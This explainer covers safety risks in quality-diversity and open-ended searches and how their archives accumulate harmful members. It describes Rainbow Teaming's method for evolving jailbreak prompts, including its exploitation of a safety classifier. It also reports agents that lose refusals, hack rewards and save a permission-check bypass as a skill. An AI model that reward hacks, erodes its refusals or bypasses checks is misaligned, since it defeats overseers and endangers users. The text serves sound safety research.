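# Safety practices for automated searches that keep every behavioral niche

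## What is a search that keeps every behavioral niche?

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimization methods that look for the best solution of each kind instead of one best solution overall. It grew out of evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science in which programs copy candidate solutions, alter the copies and select among them. Early on, researchers used these methods to find thousands of ways for a single robot to walk. More recently, they have used them to evolve prompts for language models, computer programs and software agents.

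Every such search keeps an archive of what it has found and produces new candidates from it. An archive that holds the best example of every kind will also hold good examples of kinds that nobody asked for. Some of those may be dangerous, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain a poison or a program that damages the computer it runs on. People who run these searches have to decide how to record, inspect, restrict, delete and share the results. No published standard for this appears to exist. Relevant practices are scattered across AI papers and older fields, such as virology and malware research, where people have long had to store dangerous things.

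### One best solution, or the best of each kind

An ordinary optimizer takes a measure of quality and returns the solution that scores highest on it. If the measure is a walking robot's speed, it returns one fast robot or a small handful. A quality-diversity search also needs a description of the ways in which solutions may differ. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives the example of robot designs that vary in height and weight. The search looks for the fastest robot that is tall and heavy, the fastest that is tall and light, and so on through every combination. Most of these robots are much slower than the fastest one overall, but the search keeps them because it compares each robot only with others of similar height and weight.

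*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, points out that engineers rarely build the optimum their software returns. They run optimizers early in a project to see what the options are, and a few thousand good and varied designs serve that purpose better than one. In robotics, a large collection also provides backups if a gait that works in simulation fails on the real machine. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) describes a six-legged robot that coped with unforeseen damage by switching to another gait from its stored collection. Diversity can even protect against a badly chosen score. In *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (Mashak, Schrum and Alexander, 2026), a conventional evolutionary algorithm optimizing a single optical property ended up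 with molecules so unstable that they were practically worthless. A quality-diversity search on the same score largely avoided this problem.

The *fitness* of a solution is the score used to compare it with other solutions. Its *descriptor* is a set of measured or assigned features that describe what kind of solution it is, such as height and weight. A *niche* is one region of the space of possible descriptors. If the designer has divided that space into a grid, each niche is a *cell*. The *elite* of a niche is the highest-scoring solution found there so far. The *archive* is the stored collection of solutions, from which the search also draws its parents, and each stored solution is a *member*. If f(θ) is the fitness of a candidate θ and b(θ) is its descriptor, the search looks for the θ with the highest f(θ) among those with b(θ) = b, for every descriptor value b.

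That formula is hard to apply because, as Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues note, nobody knows a candidate's descriptor before evaluating it. A robot's height can be read off its blueprint, but its energy use can be measured only when it walks. This matters for safety, although the robotics literature has little reason to dwell on it, because when a descriptor depends on behavior, the search must run a candidate before it can tell what kind of behavior the candidate has.

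### MAP-Elites by hand

Mouret and Clune introduced the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). The user chooses a fitness measure, the dimensions of the descriptor, and how finely to divide each dimension. The search then runs as follows.

1. Seed the archive: generate a batch of random solutions, evaluate them, and put the best one for each cell into that cell.
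2. Pick a parent at random from the filled cells, each with an equal chance.
3. Vary it, by mutating a copy or by combining it with a second parent.
4. Evaluate the child, recording both its fitness and its descriptor.
5. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
6. Store the child if the cell is empty or if the child scores higher than the occupant, which the search then discards. On a tie the occupant stays.

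Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out, which in robotics can mean several million rounds.

A three-by-three grid with invented numbers is enough to show the effect. The solutions are walking robots, fitness is speed in centimeters per second, and height and weight are each divided into three classes. Two random robots seed the archive. Robot A is short and light and walks at 40, while robot B is tall and heavy and walks at 20.

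- The search picks A. Its child C is light and of medium height and walks at 30. The cell is empty, so C goes in, although it is slower than its parent.
- The search picks B. Its child D is also tall and heavy but manages only 15. B holds that cell with 20, so D is lost.
- The search picks C. Its child E is short and light and walks at 60, which beats A's 40. E takes the cell and A disappears.
- The search picks B again. Its child F is tall, of medium weight, and barely moves, at 5. The cell is empty, so F goes in.
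- The search picks F. Its child G is medium in both height and weight and walks at 90. That cell is empty too.

The archive now looks like this:

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tall** | empty | F, 5 | B, 20 |
| **Medium height** | C, 30 | G, 90 | empty |
| **Short** | E, 60 | empty | empty |

G, the fastest robot in the grid, is a child of F, the slowest. F got in because the rule in step 6 sets no minimum standard, so an empty cell admits any robot that lands in it. An optimizer that bred only from its current best would have discarded F and would have had to find some other way to G. A is no longer in the archive, but its child C and grandchild E fill two of the five occupied cells.

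On real problems the grids are much larger. Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". Their grid measured 512 by 512 cells, with the cost of a network's connections on one axis and its modularity on the other. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than a conventional evolutionary algorithm did, and with better networks. Its single best network was also better, even though the conventional algorithm searched only for the best network. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary.

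### Novelty search and stepping stones

Novelty search, an older algorithm, does not use fitness. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) rewarded each candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates. A candidate's novelty score is its average distance, in descriptor space, from its *k* nearest neighbors in the current population and an archive of earlier novel individuals. Candidates that score above a threshold enter the archive. The search never measures progress toward a goal, so the experimenters check separately whether any candidate has reached it.

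Lehman and Stanley tried this on a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends lie temptingly close to the exit. When they rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, the robots piled up in the dead ends, and only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. Selecting parents at random solved it in 4 of 40. Novelty search, with a robot's finishing position as its behavior, solved it in 39 of 40. The method has a plain weakness, which they also demonstrated. With two outer walls removed, a robot could earn novelty forever by wandering off in a slightly different direction through the empty space outside, and novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs. (Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, with 2 of 100.)

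The maze is hard for a goal-driven search because the route to the exit first leads away from it. An intermediate point on such a route is called a *stepping stone*, a member that is useful mainly because later, better members descend from it. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues, 2020) defines a stepping stone as any ancestor of the final solution, whatever its own merit. Robot F is one. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) adds that stepping stones need not look more and more like the eventual solution, and that nobody knows in advance which members will turn out to be stepping stones. The search therefore keeps weak members as parents if they differ from what it already has.

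Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four randomly chosen elites and found that most children landed near their parents on the grid, but the full lineages covered long distances across it. Nordmoen and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with two goal-driven algorithms on modular robots. MAP-Elites produced more varied and faster ancestors, and more varied ancestry was correlated with higher final speed. This is only a correlation, but it is in the expected direction. Self-modifying software shows something similar. The best coding agent evolved in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

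The evidence is more mixed when language models write the candidates. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested the components of OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs with MAP-Elites and several parallel populations. The study compared 30 search recipes at equal budgets on three mathematical problems with four models, generating more than 3.1 million model outputs. No recipe was reliably best, and the full OpenEvolve system generally ranked below simpler variants. Occasionally drawing a parent from the whole history of the run, including weak programs, helped on some combinations of model and problem and hurt on others. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for its own system, which clearly needed MAP-Elites to surpass the results of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolving system.

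The larger comparison deserves more weight because it was designed to separate real effects from lucky runs, though it covers only models of up to 120 billion parameters. The experiments suggest that barring certain members from breeding may sometimes do no harm to the search, but the effect has to be measured case by case. This is an inference, since none of the experiments removed members for safety reasons.

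### How much an archive keeps

Archives differ in how many members they retain. The classic MAP-Elites grid keeps one elite per cell, so its size is capped, at nine in the example above, and each improvement replaces the previous elite in its cell. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues also describe a version without a grid, in which a newcomer enters if it lies far enough from every existing member or outscores its nearest neighbors. Such an archive needs protection against erosion, in which slightly better solutions near the middle of the descriptor space can gradually displace unusual ones at the edges.

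Other archives keep several members per cell, for one of two reasons. The first is noise. A mediocre solution can win a cell through one lucky measurement, and later candidates may never replace it. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) gives each cell room for many members, 50 in its experiments. Every new candidate enters its cell whatever its score, and if the cell is full, it replaces a randomly chosen member. Fitness matters only when the search picks a parent within the cell, favoring higher scorers. A poor solution can therefore stay in the cell with the best one for some time, and may even be chosen as a parent.

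The second reason is that users often care about more than one score. A molecule may need to be stable as well as optically useful. In one of the algorithms that Mashak and colleagues tested, each cell holds a Pareto front, which is a set of solutions where none dominates another. One solution dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The algorithm adds a new solution to a cell if no solution already there dominates it, and removes any that the new one dominates. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) extends the idea to archives without a grid.

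A third kind of archive keeps every viable variant, so variants don't compete for space. It is a growing tree in which each branch runs from a parent to the children made from it. The archive of Zhang and colleagues, for example, admits any agent that compiles and can still edit code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a similar archive that records all agent variants generated, each with its source code and its results on the tasks it attempted. The tree grows for as long as the run lasts and retains the *lineage*, the record of which members came from which parents. A bare grid loses this record whenever an elite is replaced.

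Working systems mix these designs. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), OpenEvolve splits its programs into "islands", each with its own grid. A child normally joins its parent's island and competes there for a cell, while a separate list tracks the top performers from all islands. In the version that Gupta and colleagues rebuilt, the search can also draw on the full history of evaluated programs. A program that has lost its cell may therefore still be on disk and eligible as a parent, so "the archive" in such a system is several stores with different rules.

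A search does not always need to keep everything. When Lehman and Stanley capped their novelty archive at 250 entries, with each new entry replacing the oldest, all 40 runs still solved the hard maze. It is unclear how far this result carries over from a small maze to an archive of agents.

### When a search counts as open-ended

Writers on these methods often also discuss *open-ended search*, an overlapping but different idea. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. Roughly, the system keeps surprising you, but studying its past output helps you understand what comes next.

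They make this precise with prediction errors. The system produces artifacts one after another. An observer who has seen everything up to time t tries to predict the artifact that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the size of the error and E for its average over chance. Novelty then means:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, in other words, and some artifact further ahead will always be harder to predict than the one now in view. Learnability means:

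for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays fixed and the knowledge grows. An observer who has watched for longer predicts the same artifact better.

Novelty and learnability each rule out something the other would allow. A television showing pure static is learnable, because a viewer soon grasps the statistics of the noise, but it then stops being novel. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs may be open-ended to an engineering student but not to a mouse, which could learn nothing from it. Because no real observer watches forever, Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example is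 AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

Quality-diversity search does not guarantee this. It is meant to cover a descriptor space with good solutions, and the user may have fixed that space and its grid before the run began. The three-by-three grid can only ever hold nine kinds of robot. Once the cells are full, the search can only replace robots with faster ones, and an observer who has studied the map will eventually stop being surprised. Hughes and colleagues do not put it this way, but the definition implies that a search with a fixed, finite grid will usually be open-ended for a while at most.

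A search that keeps every behavioral niche can still be part of an open-ended system. Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended. It uses a quality-diversity algorithm to keep inventing obstacle courses for simulated walkers, though even POET should stall once its agents can cross every terrain that its settings can express. An open-ended system doesn't need a map of niches, and Hughes and colleagues also count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself. An overseer can in principle check a small fixed grid cell by cell, but an open-ended search keeps producing things that the overseer can't predict well from what they currently know.

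### What the members can be

MAP-Elites runs the same way whatever its members are, but it needs a way to vary them, a score and a descriptor. In the robotics work, the members are gaits, stored as lists of numbers that control the joints. Mashak and colleagues stored molecules as short strings of text. *RadonBench* (2026) describes a search whose members are programs that construct sets of points for geometry problems. The members in *DEI* (2026) are "warriors", small programs that fight one another for control of a simulated computer's memory. In the trees of self-modifying software, each member is a complete agent that can read, write and execute code. In Rainbow Teaming, a method for finding weaknesses in chatbots, the members are prompts that draw out harmful answers.

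Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems without direction could create things with dangerous uses as well as good ones, and that the danger grows when the system acts directly on its surroundings. They do not rank the kinds of member by risk. The kinds can be roughly ordered by what has to happen before a stored member causes harm, though this order is an inference that no study has tested. Someone only has to copy a prompt into a chatbot. A program has to run, and the damage it can do depends on what the machine lets it access. An agent also has to run, but it then chooses its own next steps and may have tools and a network connection to carry them out. A molecule is stored as a design, which someone with a laboratory would have to make. A gait has to be run on a robot.

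## Why do these searches accumulate harmful members?

An ordinary quality-diversity search neither seeks nor avoids harm. Harmful members build up in its archive because of four design choices that help the search cover its descriptor space. Published descriptions of the algorithms document all four choices, but their effect on harmful members is an inference, because nobody appears to have counted the harmful members in such an archive.

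### Four design choices that let harm in

Members compete only within their own niche. Mouret and Clune explain why with an example from Lehman and Stanley, in which judging all creatures on speed would make butterflies and bacteria race bears and badgers. A harmful design can therefore be worse than thousands of benign ones and still survive, as long as it beats the others in its niche. The search will also keep improving it. Mouret and Clune consider it a strength that MAP-Elites keeps any improvement in any region, however poor that region is compared with the rest of the map. A niche that starts with weak malware may end up with competent malware.

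An empty cell accepts any solution that falls in it. This rule has hardly changed since 2015, and *DéjàQ* (2026), a system that evolves questions for training a language model, still follows it. Researchers also judge these algorithms partly by coverage, the share of fillable cells that a run fills. Tuning a search for coverage therefore means tuning it to reach unusual cells, including any harmful ones. Some cells still stay empty, either because no possible solution belongs there or because the search never finds one.

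These searches let weak members become parents. MAP-Elites chooses parents uniformly, so a poor and harmful member is as likely to be chosen as the best benign one. In the coding-agent archive of Zhang and colleagues, better agents are more likely to be chosen, but every agent keeps some chance. Experimenters have good reason to keep weak members as possible parents. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) biased parent choice toward high scorers in a search for ways to move a simulated robot. A mild bias, which made the most favored member about seven times as likely to be picked as the least favored, did as well as uniform choice. A strong bias, with a ratio of about 22,000, cut coverage from nearly all niches to about half and hardly changed the best fitness.

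Descriptors usually leave out harm. In one of Mouret and Clune's examples, a search for drugs, fitness is the drug's efficacy and the descriptors are the molecule's size, its production cost and how quickly it perishes. Neither the fitness nor the descriptors include toxicity. Mashak and colleagues sorted their molecules by the number of heavy atoms, from 5 to 30, and the number of bonds between them, from 4 to 32. If a poisonous molecule and a harmless one had the same counts, they would share a cell, and the search would keep the one with the better optical score, but nobody could tell from the map whether it was the poisonous one.

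Using toxicity as a descriptor would make the harm visible, but it would also create cells for toxic molecules, and the search would then try to fill each one with the highest-scoring toxic molecule it could find.

### Why a fitness penalty does not remove a harmful member

Another remedy, subtracting a penalty from the fitness of harmful candidates, can still leave them in the archive. Suppose an archive has two cells. Cell A holds a benign member with a fitness of 0.9, and cell B holds a harmful one with a fitness of 0.6. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the harmful member's fitness to 0.1, but it stays in the archive because nothing else occupies its cell. Uniform selection still picks it as a parent half the time.

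A bigger penalty would not help. Cells set no minimum score, so a harmful member would stay even with a fitness of minus one million. A single-best optimizer would have returned A with or without the penalty. It would need the penalty only if the harmful solution scored highest, say 0.95, and the penalty would then work by lowering that score to 0.45, below A's 0.9.

In the grid, the penalty starts to matter when another candidate reaches cell B. A benign newcomer scoring 0.3 would have lost to the old member's raw score of 0.6, but it beats the penalized score of 0.1 and takes the cell. This can happen only if benign solutions can land in cell B. If the descriptor places only harmful solutions there, every candidate in the cell loses the same 0.5 and the ranking doesn't change. A harmful newcomer with a raw score of 0.8 drops to 0.3, beats the old member's 0.1 and replaces it. Within that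 cell, the search optimizes harmful solutions exactly as it would without a penalty.

A lower score has different effects in other archives. In the growing tree of Zhang and colleagues, it would make an agent less likely to become a parent but would not remove it. Calamita and colleagues studied Dominated Novelty Search, which has no cells. It gives each member a competition score, which is the average distance in descriptor space to its three nearest neighbors among members with equal or higher fitness. After each batch of children, it ranks old and new members together by this score and keeps the top ones up to a fixed capacity.

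A fitness penalty can help remove a harmful member here. In a simplified example that counts one fitter neighbor instead of three, a harmful member has a fitness of 0.6 and its nearest fitter neighbor is 5 units away, so its competition score is 5. A benign member 1 unit away doesn't count because its fitness is only 0.3. If a penalty lowers the harmful member's fitness to 0.1, the benign member becomes its nearest fitter neighbor and the harmful member's score falls to 1. In a full archive, that may be enough to evict it. If the harmful member has no close neighbors, however, its score stays high and it survives, much as it would in a grid. This follows from the published rule, but Calamita and colleagues did not test penalties for harm.

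Keeping harmful candidates out of a grid requires an admission rule. Constrained archives have one, since they treat harm as a separate condition instead of deducting it from the score. Deleting a harmful member by hand only empties its cell, which the search can then fill with another harmful candidate.

### Harm as the goal, as a by-product, and as an action

Some searches are designed to find harmful members. In Rainbow Teaming and similar methods, the experimenter defines fitness so that a prompt scores higher when it draws out a more harmful answer. An empty cell means a kind of attack that the search has not yet found, and a full archive is a success. The people running such a search can assume that every member is dangerous and concentrate on who gets to read them.

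Harm that arises as a by-product is harder to handle, because nobody knows which members are harmful, or whether any are. The best measurements come from agents that learn from their own experience, though these agents do not use quality-diversity archives. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and distill strategies from its past attempts. At first it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the distilled strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, though the experimenters had not asked for either change.

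Harmful behavior can also become less common during a search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrote the code of an AI research agent. Over 99 proposed rewrites, it accepted seven successive improvements. The rate of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the task was meant to achieve, fell from 55% to 32% on a type of task not used for selection. Selection relied on scores hidden from the agents while they worked, so a trick that inflated only the visible score gave no advantage.

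These results suggest that unwanted harm is common but not inevitable, and that it depends on what the selection rewards. Neither result transfers directly to a niche archive. Srikanth and colleagues' system always edited the best agent so far, so it would not have built on a cheating agent that scored worse. A search that kept every niche could have stored that agent in its own cell and bred from it.

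When the member is an agent that can act, it may do harm before it is stored. The search has to run a new agent to score it, and the agent can do damage during that run even if the archive later rejects it. Screening only stored members would be too late to prevent this. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe how the danger might then pass down a lineage. In their example, two coding agents find the same way around a permission check, and one forgets it while the other saves it as a reusable skill. The second agent earns a high score and uses the skill again, and a model trained on its work may learn the same shortcut.

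Gong and colleagues propose putting security checks into the selection step so that the search never keeps such a shortcut. They also warn that a lasting change is not necessarily unsafe, and that when several descendants fail in the same way, the failures may have a shared cause instead of coming from an inherited flaw.

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behavior in their agents, which ran in sandboxes (isolated environments) with limited network access and worked only on coding benchmarks. But they warned that if the benchmarks leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations. Their system had fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also modify the procedure they use to make modifications. Checking that procedure only before the run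 starts is therefore not enough.

A single archive can belong to more than one of these cases. A search for agents that are good at breaking into computers would select for harmful behavior and also execute it during evaluation, so it would need tight control over who can read the archive and strong containment while the agents run.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can control a creative search without making it less creative. They distinguish the *ideal objective*, which is what the experimenter wants, from the *explicit incentives*, which are what the algorithm rewards. The ideal objective includes the unspoken wish that nobody gets hurt. If the search produces agents that learn, there are also *agent incentives*, the things those agents come to pursue.

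In ordinary optimization, the explicit incentive is close to a direct translation of the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more of a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Biological evolution illustrates this if we treat it as though its purpose had been to create beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. Humans then acquired incentives of their own, such as hunger, which once helped them survive and now contributes to obesity.

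Much AI safety research treats such gaps as faults and tries to close them, but Ecoffet and colleagues think open-ended search may need them. They think most of what people value, including love, justice and art, exists because humans stopped devoting themselves to reproduction. If so, forcing every product of a search to serve the search's incentive could destroy what made the search worth running. The argument relies heavily on one favorable case. Humans outgrew evolution's incentive in ways humans like, but that is no reason to expect another system to do the same.

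The choice between open and restricted search resembles a choice between two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and share everything. The other has a central agency that assigns research and restricts what scientists may tell each other. The controlled society will probably progress slowly, while the free one may also discover and publish better ways to build weapons. A quality-diversity archive is closer to the free society because it keeps every kind of discovery and makes them all available as parents.

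Ecoffet and colleagues collected mixed evidence about steering such processes. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of evolution afterwards. But the release of cane toads in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem it was meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations.

One of their proposed benchmarks, Selective Discovery, applies directly to niche archives. A MAP-Elites search receives a list of desirable niches and a list of undesirable ones. It must choose which members reproduce so that it finds high-scoring solutions for the desirable niches without ever finding any for the undesirable ones. In a simpler version, a novelty search must discover as many behaviors as possible without ever evaluating a robot that hits a wall. They gave no results for either version.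 The MAP-Elites version also assumes that harmful and harmless solutions fall into different niches, so that someone can list the undesirable niches beforehand. That might work for prompts sorted by type of crime, but not for molecules sorted by their number of atoms.

### When a safety judgment goes out of date

In the position paper *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, first posted in 2025 and revised for the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are inherently hard to judge safe in advance. They define safety as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks. The usual definition, freedom from specified errors, doesn't fit a system whose designers cannot list its possible outputs.

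Sheth and colleagues start from the definition of novelty by Hughes and colleagues, in which some later artifact is always harder to predict. They assume that a larger prediction error means the observer gave that artifact a lower probability, and argue that the observer therefore cannot foresee whether future artifacts will be safe. In their example, a system that makes scientific discoveries eventually produces the recipe for a dangerous virus, which the people who approved the system at the start could not have predicted.

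In the 2026 version they use a risk estimate, R_t, made with the knowledge available at time t, and state a condition under which it fails for later artifacts. A simple way to write such a condition is to let H(A) stand for the harm that an artifact A would really cause and δ for the most harm the observer will accept. A judgment made at time t then fails if, for some later artifact A,

R_t(A) ≤ δ < H(A).

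The estimate was acceptable and the real harm is not.

Novelty alone does not imply that a search will accumulate harmful members, because novelty is defined in terms of prediction error rather than harm. AlphaGo, for example, kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, but they were all ways of choosing legal moves in Go, and an observer could have correctly predicted from the start that none would injure anybody. Novelty also does not guarantee that artifacts become very unpredictable, because prediction errors can rise forever without reaching 2, as in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on.

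The conclusion also requires that the system can produce something whose harm exceeds δ, and that the observer cannot recognize that danger without predicting the particular artifact. The second assumption does not always hold. A person can be quite sure that an archive of attack prompts will contain dangerous ones without being able to predict any single prompt. In the 2026 version, Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for misalignment, saying that the corresponding condition does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

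A search can be dangerous without being open-ended. A fixed grid may still have a harmful member in one cell long after it has stopped surprising anyone. For a particular archive, asking what its members could do at worst is therefore more useful than asking whether the search meets the definition of open-endedness.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that an open-ended system cannot have speed, novelty and safety all at once. Speed is the rate at which it produces artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well they stay within set limits. Which of the three to compromise depends on the application. Drug discovery should accept slower search and less novelty for the sake of safety. Games and art can tolerate more risk in return for variety. A self-driving car must react quickly and reliably, so novelty matters less.

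Suppose reviewers can check 100 unfamiliar members a day and the search produces 1,000. They can let 900 through unchecked, slow the search down, or confine it to familiar kinds that an automatic screen can handle. The conflict in this example comes from limited reviewing capacity, so a better screen would ease it. Sheth and colleagues call the relationship an "impossible triangle", but they offer neither a proof nor an experiment, and the term is stronger than their argument supports.

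Their suggestions for reducing the risks are also untested. Several concern oversight. A person could decide which artifacts the search may build on. A lightweight monitor could check every artifact and pass doubtful ones to a larger model or a human. The overseer might itself evolve alongside the search to keep up with new kinds of artifact. They also suggest a second open-ended search that deliberately generates harmful artifacts, to measure how close the main search is getting to them. That second search would build an archive of harmful artifacts, which its operators would have to protect.

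Other suggestions constrain the search itself. It could stay close to known behavior, reject candidates whose chance of being safe is too low, obey a few fixed rules, or keep within a "complexity budget" so people can still understand what it makes. Sheth and colleagues add that safety training and tests should continue throughout the run, and that the tests should get harder as the system becomes more capable.

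In a niche archive, the distance limit protects against harm only if harmful things lie far from harmless ones in the space where the search measures distance. When the descriptors are counts of atoms and bonds, a poison may be very close to a medicine. A rule that checks for harm directly would avoid this problem, though it would depend on how good the check is.

### The case against worrying too much

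Sheth and colleagues partly agree with the view that open-ended methods are mainly a way to make AI safer. They point to work that uses MAP-Elites to find varied attack prompts and then trains models to resist them, and they want safety researchers to use such methods more. This is a good reason to run the searches, but it doesn't make the archive any safer to hold, because an attacker can use the same prompts against another model.

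Many searches work in narrow domains, such as Go or simulated walking, where it is hard to see how any member could cause serious harm. Skeptics are largely right that there is little to worry about in these cases, and Sheth and colleagues accept lighter safety measures for games and art. But they disagree with the broader objection that safety work can wait because current open-ended systems are too weak to do great harm. They argue that developers should build in safety from the beginning, before harm occurs. They base this argument on prudence and offer no data for it, but the drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured gives some support to starting early, at least for agents that write and run code.

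A more practical worry is that heavy constraints will ruin the search. Sheth and colleagues reply that rules cut off only part of the space and leave the system free to explore the rest. But the rules may also keep the search from reaching some of the rest, because a useful member that can descend only from a forbidden one will never be found.

The nearest evidence comes from Calamita and colleagues, who altered the rule that decides which members survive by adding a second measure of how crowded a member's surroundings were. When the new measure had a weight of one quarter, the search kept 96% to 99% of its usual score for combined quality and diversity on three simulated tasks. When it replaced the old measure entirely, the search kept 61% to 79%. The change was unrelated to safety, though, and banning a few harmful cells might lower the score by more or less than this.

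People who cannot control what a search discovers can still restrict who reads its archive and where its members run. Safety measures would therefore still have a use if discovery were uncontrollable. Sheth and colleagues also record the opposing view that open-ended systems are uncontrollable by nature, which would make such measures futile.

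## What does Rainbow Teaming store, and how dangerous is it?

Rainbow Teaming is the best-documented search that deliberately fills an archive with harmful members. It applies MAP-Elites to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues at Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford used it to attack chatbots in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). Most of the models they attacked were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but later systems still build on the design.

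### How the search fills its grid

The archive is a grid with ten risk categories on one axis and ten attack styles on the other. A risk category is a harmful subject, such as fraud or self-harm. An attack style is a way of wording or framing a request so that the chatbot is less likely to refuse it. Each cell holds one prompt, so a full archive holds 100.

Rainbow Teaming uses three language models. The *Target* is the chatbot under attack, the *Mutator* rewrites old prompts into new ones, and the *Judge* compares the Target's answers. The search starts with some initial prompts in the grid, and each iteration then runs as follows.

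1. Pick a parent prompt at random from the archive.
2. Pick a different cell as the destination, favoring cells where the current attack works badly.
3. Have the Mutator rewrite the parent twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
4. Drop the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the Target and record the answer.
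6. Store the prompt if the cell is empty. Otherwise, have the Judge compare the new answer with the stored one, and keep the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it evaluates the prompt, partly because a classifier might sort finished prompts wrongly. A cell's label therefore records the instruction given to the Mutator, which the Mutator may not have followed. Some evidence suggests that it usually followed the assigned risk category. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted 95% of the prompts aimed at Llama 2-chat 7B as successful attacks, and an attack counted only if the answer was unsafe in the assigned category. This test did not check whether the prompts used the assigned attack styles.

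The Judge compares only the two answers, not the prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried using Llama Guard's score instead of the Judge to decide which prompt to keep. That search soon reached the maximum score of 1.0 in many cells and then made few further changes. GPT-4 rated the resulting attacks as less successful than Llama Guard did, which suggests that the search was exploiting flaws in the classifier. The Judge's comparisons have no maximum score, so the version that used them kept replacing successful attacks with more harmful ones. A full archive can therefore keep getting more dangerous as long as the search runs.

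Rainbow Teaming works better when it can use a stored prompt to create prompts for other cells. Two reduced versions of the method were tested against Llama 2-chat 7B. One ignored the archive and wrote every new prompt from scratch. The other used stored prompts as parents, but each child could compete only for its parent's cell. Both had lower success rates than the full method. Samvelyan and colleagues also used the method to find trivia questions that a small model gets wrong. In that test, writing from scratch lowered the average fitness from 0.91 to 0.79 and the share of filled cells from 97% to 90%.

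A prompt about one crime can thus be a useful ancestor for a prompt about another. Leaving a risk category out of the grid may not make prompts in that category much harder to find, since the remaining categories could still supply good starting points. The experiments did not test this inference.

The similarity check in step 4 uses BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and discards about 24% of the Mutator's prompts. Removing the check raised the success rate of the final attacks from 92% to 99% but made the prompts much more alike. Their average overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and a standard compression program could shrink the set to about a sixth of its size instead of a third. The search had found a few very effective prompts and reused them across many cells. A defender might block many of these similar prompts at once, so the more varied archive may be harder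 to defend against despite its lower success rate.

### Prompts, answers and leftovers

The published pseudocode returns two grids, one with the prompts and one with the Target's answers to them. The search needs the answers because the Judge compares each new answer with the stored one. An operator who thinks of the archive as a list of prompts may overlook the answers.

The answers may be more dangerous than the prompts, because someone who copies a prompt still needs a vulnerable chatbot to get the information an answer already contains. The Judge's instructions list step-by-step directions for a crime among the things that make an answer more harmful, so the search favors answers that contain them. A small Target such as Llama 2-chat 7B may have given vague or wrong directions, and a more capable one would probably give better ones. These are inferences, because the evaluators rated whether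 answers were unsafe, not whether the directions would work.

Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for prompts that elicit insecure code or help with cyberattacks. An automatic test classified all 100 prompts in each archive as malicious, for all four models they attacked. Human experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them. If such an archive keeps the models' answers, it may also be a collection of attack code.

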